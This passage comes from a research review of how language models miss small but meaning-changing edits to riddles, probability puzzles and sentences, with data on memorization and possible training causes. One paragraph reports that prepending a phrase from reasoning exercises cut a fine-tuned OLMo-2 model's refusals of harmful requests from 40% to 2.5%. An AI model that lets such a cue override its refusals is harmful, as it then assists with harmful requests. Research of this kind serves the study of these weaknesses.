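The best evidence for memorization comes from a June 2026 experiment that measured it separately. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

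Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, the models gave an inventive answer where a literal one was right. A group of 100 people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, which makes it hard to argue that "How is this possible?" would lead any sensible reader to look for a trick. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most of the people had no remembered answer to give. A fairer comparison would test people who knew the originals well.

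To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Each one-unit rise in the memorization measure multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. If accuracy started at 50% on both, a one-unit rise would bring it to 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

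This is close to the kind of forecast that the accounts of undersensitivity need. A tester could measure how well a model has memorized the original riddles and use that to predict which altered ones it will get wrong. But the effect is modest, and it doesn't predict which edits to a riddle the model will miss. For example, it gives no reason to expect a model to miss a change from "Friday" to "Monday" but notice a change in the number of days.

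Another June 2026 study, *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), includes a reversed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal, and switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the reversed version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire. The host, who can't tell it from the other sheep, opens a door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

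The contestant should now stay. Each door is equally likely to hide the billionaire's sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car.

- If the contestant picked the billionaire's sheep (probability 1/3), the host must reveal the ordinary one.
- If the contestant picked the car (1/3), the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives 1/6.
- If the contestant picked the ordinary sheep, the host can't reveal it, so this case drops out.

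The chance that the contestant already has the billionaire's sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. Several models still gave the standard advice to switch. A typing mistake can't explain this, because the new story is too elaborate to be one. The models may have remembered the standard answer, but some may have made an ordinary mistake on a problem that people also find hard.

The rest of the study is less relevant to undersensitivity. It tested eight models, each with and without reasoning. They averaged 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. When the researchers disguised classic problems in new stories with the same mathematical structure, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The disguised problems still called for the same method, so the failure is closer to oversensitivity.

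### Plausibility and grammar as cues

Memory of a particular puzzle can't explain errors on sentences that a model has probably never seen. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2026) uses sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Each is paired with a sentence that has the same grammar but an unlikely meaning, such as one in which mailmen prescribe medicine and doctors deliver mail. Like the swap of doctor and lawyer in HANS, these pairs test whether a model works out who did what or relies on something easier.

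In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, the easier cue is knowledge of what usually happens. Six models answered 9,720 questions about sentences at six levels of complexity, and they generally did better when the meaning was plausible. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew with complexity, to a median of up to 26.8 points. In people's results, the gap did not grow steadily.

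The growth with sentence length helps to rule out the possibility that the models were sensibly correcting the text, because a reader who assumes that the writer mixed up the mailman and the doctor should do so as readily in a short sentence as in a long one. The models more likely fell back on plausibility when the grammar became hard to follow. That pattern fits the cue-based account, but it also shows that the cue's influence depends on how difficult the alternative is for the model.

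Sentence patterns can also act as cues. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* created such a cue by fine-tuning OLMo-2, a model with published training data, on 21,606 statements that linked pairs of names, such as Paris and France. Each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. The paper then changed the wording in several ways and measured how often the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, still gave the name from training.

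| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Synonyms** | 93% | 42% |
| **Antonyms** | 93% | 56% |
| **Random words with the same grammar** | 13% | 24% |

In the familiar pattern, the model treated antonyms just like synonyms. Using another subject's pattern cut accuracy by more than a third, which should not have happened if the model had only memorized which names go together. Random words in the familiar pattern mostly stopped the model from giving the trained answer, so grammar alone was not enough to produce it. The antonym results are less clear evidence of undersensitivity, because a question like "Where is Paris undefined?" has no correct answer to switch to.

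In the same study, the researchers found signs of this reliance in models they had not fine-tuned. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% for some patterns and 36% for others. But the researchers had sorted the patterns by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, so some of that gap would appear even if the model had no special link between grammar and subject.

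A test of harmful requests shows the practical risk more clearly. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 requests in their original form, but 2.5% when the researchers put a phrase from a set of reasoning exercises in front of them. The phrase didn't change what the requests meant, so this is oversensitivity to a cue rather than undersensitivity.

### People make some of the same errors

Researchers often take a model's failure on a small edit as proof that it matches patterns instead of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested that inference by giving the same everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 models. In one scenario, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. If the soup is on the table instead, the correct answer changes to "colder", but both people and models tended to keep answering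 "warmer".

People averaged 71% accuracy across the scenarios, and their accuracy by category had a correlation of 0.89 with that of Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. Changing an irrelevant word could also greatly change people's accuracy. When the scenario had coffee on the table, 79% correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because a second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again. People may instead have made a reasonable assumption about the writer. Writers don't usually mention that someone turned on a stove unless it matters, so a reader might assume that it heated the stew. That would make some of these errors similar to correcting a typo, although it doesn't explain the difference between coffee and stew.

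Frontier models made fewer of these errors than people did. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and their answers resembled people's less closely. So people can also be undersensitive to a one-word change, but not all language models share this tendency.

Studdiford and Lupyan also copied the activity of one attention head at a time from a model's run on an edited prompt into its run on the original, and measured how the answer shifted. Some heads responded mainly to relevant changes, such as "north" to "south", and others to irrelevant ones, such as "painting" to "mountain". Switching off the second group reduced the similarity between Gemma's answers and people's more than switching off the first. This helps explain why Gemma's errors resemble people's, but it doesn't show whether those heads cause the model to ignore relevant edits.

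### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should help if one of those steps records the changed detail. The results are mixed. The table adds *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026), a test of 100 questions that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the question is whether to walk or sail there.

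| Test | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Yan and colleagues, altered problems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 26.8% correct | 25.1% correct |
| **Yan and colleagues, altered problems: Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 21.4% correct | 23.8% correct |
| **Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, altered puzzles: GPT-4o and o3** | 29.5% correct | 59.7% correct |
| **Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, altered puzzles: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro** | 48.3% correct | 58.4% correct |
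| **Tang, misleading questions: GPT-5.4** | 70.7% correct | 74.0% correct |
| **Tang, misleading questions: Claude Opus 4.6** | 77.3% correct | 80.3% correct |

The largest improvement, from GPT-4o to o3, compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Switching reasoning on or off within one model changed scores by about three points or less. Tang found larger effects in both directions for particular kinds of question, including a 20-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about the scope of a word or phrase. But each kind has only five questions, so one question is worth 20 points.

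Reasoning helped more when the edit changed only a number. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports how often a small model, R1-Qwen-7B, still gave the old answer after such an edit. Averaged over 11 languages, the rate was 38% when the model had to answer immediately and 23% when it reasoned first. Reasoning lowered the rate in every language. The researchers chose problems that the model could already solve without writing out its reasoning, which probably favoured memorized answers.

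One possible reason for the difference is that a new number fits into the old method. A model that writes out the usual calculation will normally copy in the new number and get a new result. The problem about cars driving apart needs a different method, and a model that starts with the usual one can write many correct-looking steps without taking the words "opposite directions" into account. Yan and colleagues excluded edits that changed only numbers because models already handled them well.

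Long reasoning can even lead a model back to the familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a simple card-guessing problem that reasoning models mistook for a more complicated version with two cards. In Ismailov and Asanova's experiment, reasoning models reused the old solution 1.6 points more often after a reversed word, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 4 points more often after technical terms, which was. Their written explanations often changed considerably while the code still passed the original tests, so new wording in an explanation is poor evidence that the model has adapted.

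In two of the other studies, reasoning mostly helped but didn't remove the problem. Avena and colleagues found that models with reasoning generally did better on counterintuitive probability problems, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the highest score, 84%. Madhusudan and colleagues also report higher accuracy for reasoning models, although in some of their written reasoning the models still chose the plausible meaning over the grammatical one. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so their 50.7% is weak evidence of how reasoning models would do on the altered riddles.

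### Models from the second half of 2026

The 2025 failure rates are out of date. On Tang's questions, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Among the nine models tested on the altered riddles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops in accuracy from the originals, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest.

In the most recent study, *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers finished collecting questions in late July. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, some about images and some only text. The questions in a group require the same skill, but their answers can differ. The best five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right. On average, they answered all four questions correctly on all four attempts in 85.8% of groups.

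If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The reported figure is higher, so errors tend to recur on the same questions. Recurring failures should be easier to predict than random ones, but a blurry or crowded picture could cause them as easily as a shortcut could. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of all wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. More reasoning helped much less with these problems than it did with text.

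The test probably overstates how often new models fail on simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also doesn't measure undersensitivity directly, because a wrong answer might repeat the correct answer to a related question or might equally be a miscount. No published test appears to have measured how often models from late 2026 repeat their old answer after an edit to the text changes the correct label.

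### Starvation and simplicity in large models

None of these studies provides measurements that link the failures to gradient starvation or simplicity bias. They record the models' answers, and in a few cases memorization or internal activity, but not the gradients during training or the complexity of the rules a model could have learned.

Starvation is a plausible cause of errors on altered riddles. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that the standard answer follows a riddle's opening in 99% of the texts that contain it. By the earlier formula for a cue with exceptions, 2p(1 − p), the average pull on any other useful detail would fall from 0.5 to about 0.02. Training on these texts would therefore do little to teach the model that "Friday" matters at the end of the cowboy's story. However, the formula describes a classifier with two labels, while a language model predicts every word of a text.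 The model can also learn what "Friday" means from many other sentences.

Simplicity bias gives a less definite prediction because the prediction depends on how simplicity is measured. If the measure is description length, memorizing the answer to one riddle takes few bits, but memorizing thousands of answers takes many, and a general ability to read the question could replace them all. Recalling a riddle is therefore simpler than reading it only if that ability takes more bits than the memorized answers it would replace. If the measure is Boolean sensitivity, a model that repeats one answer however the details change is using the simpler function.

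The experiment with OLMo-2 comes closest to testing a cause in training, because the researchers planted the link between grammar and subject matter. It shows that such data can make a model rely on grammatical patterns. To test gradient starvation, they could add statements that break the link, vary how common these are, and record how much gradient reaches the words that carry the meaning. To test simplicity bias, they could keep the link equally reliable while making the grammatical patterns harder to recognize. Outside researchers can run both experiments on an open model, but not on one whose training only its developer can inspect.
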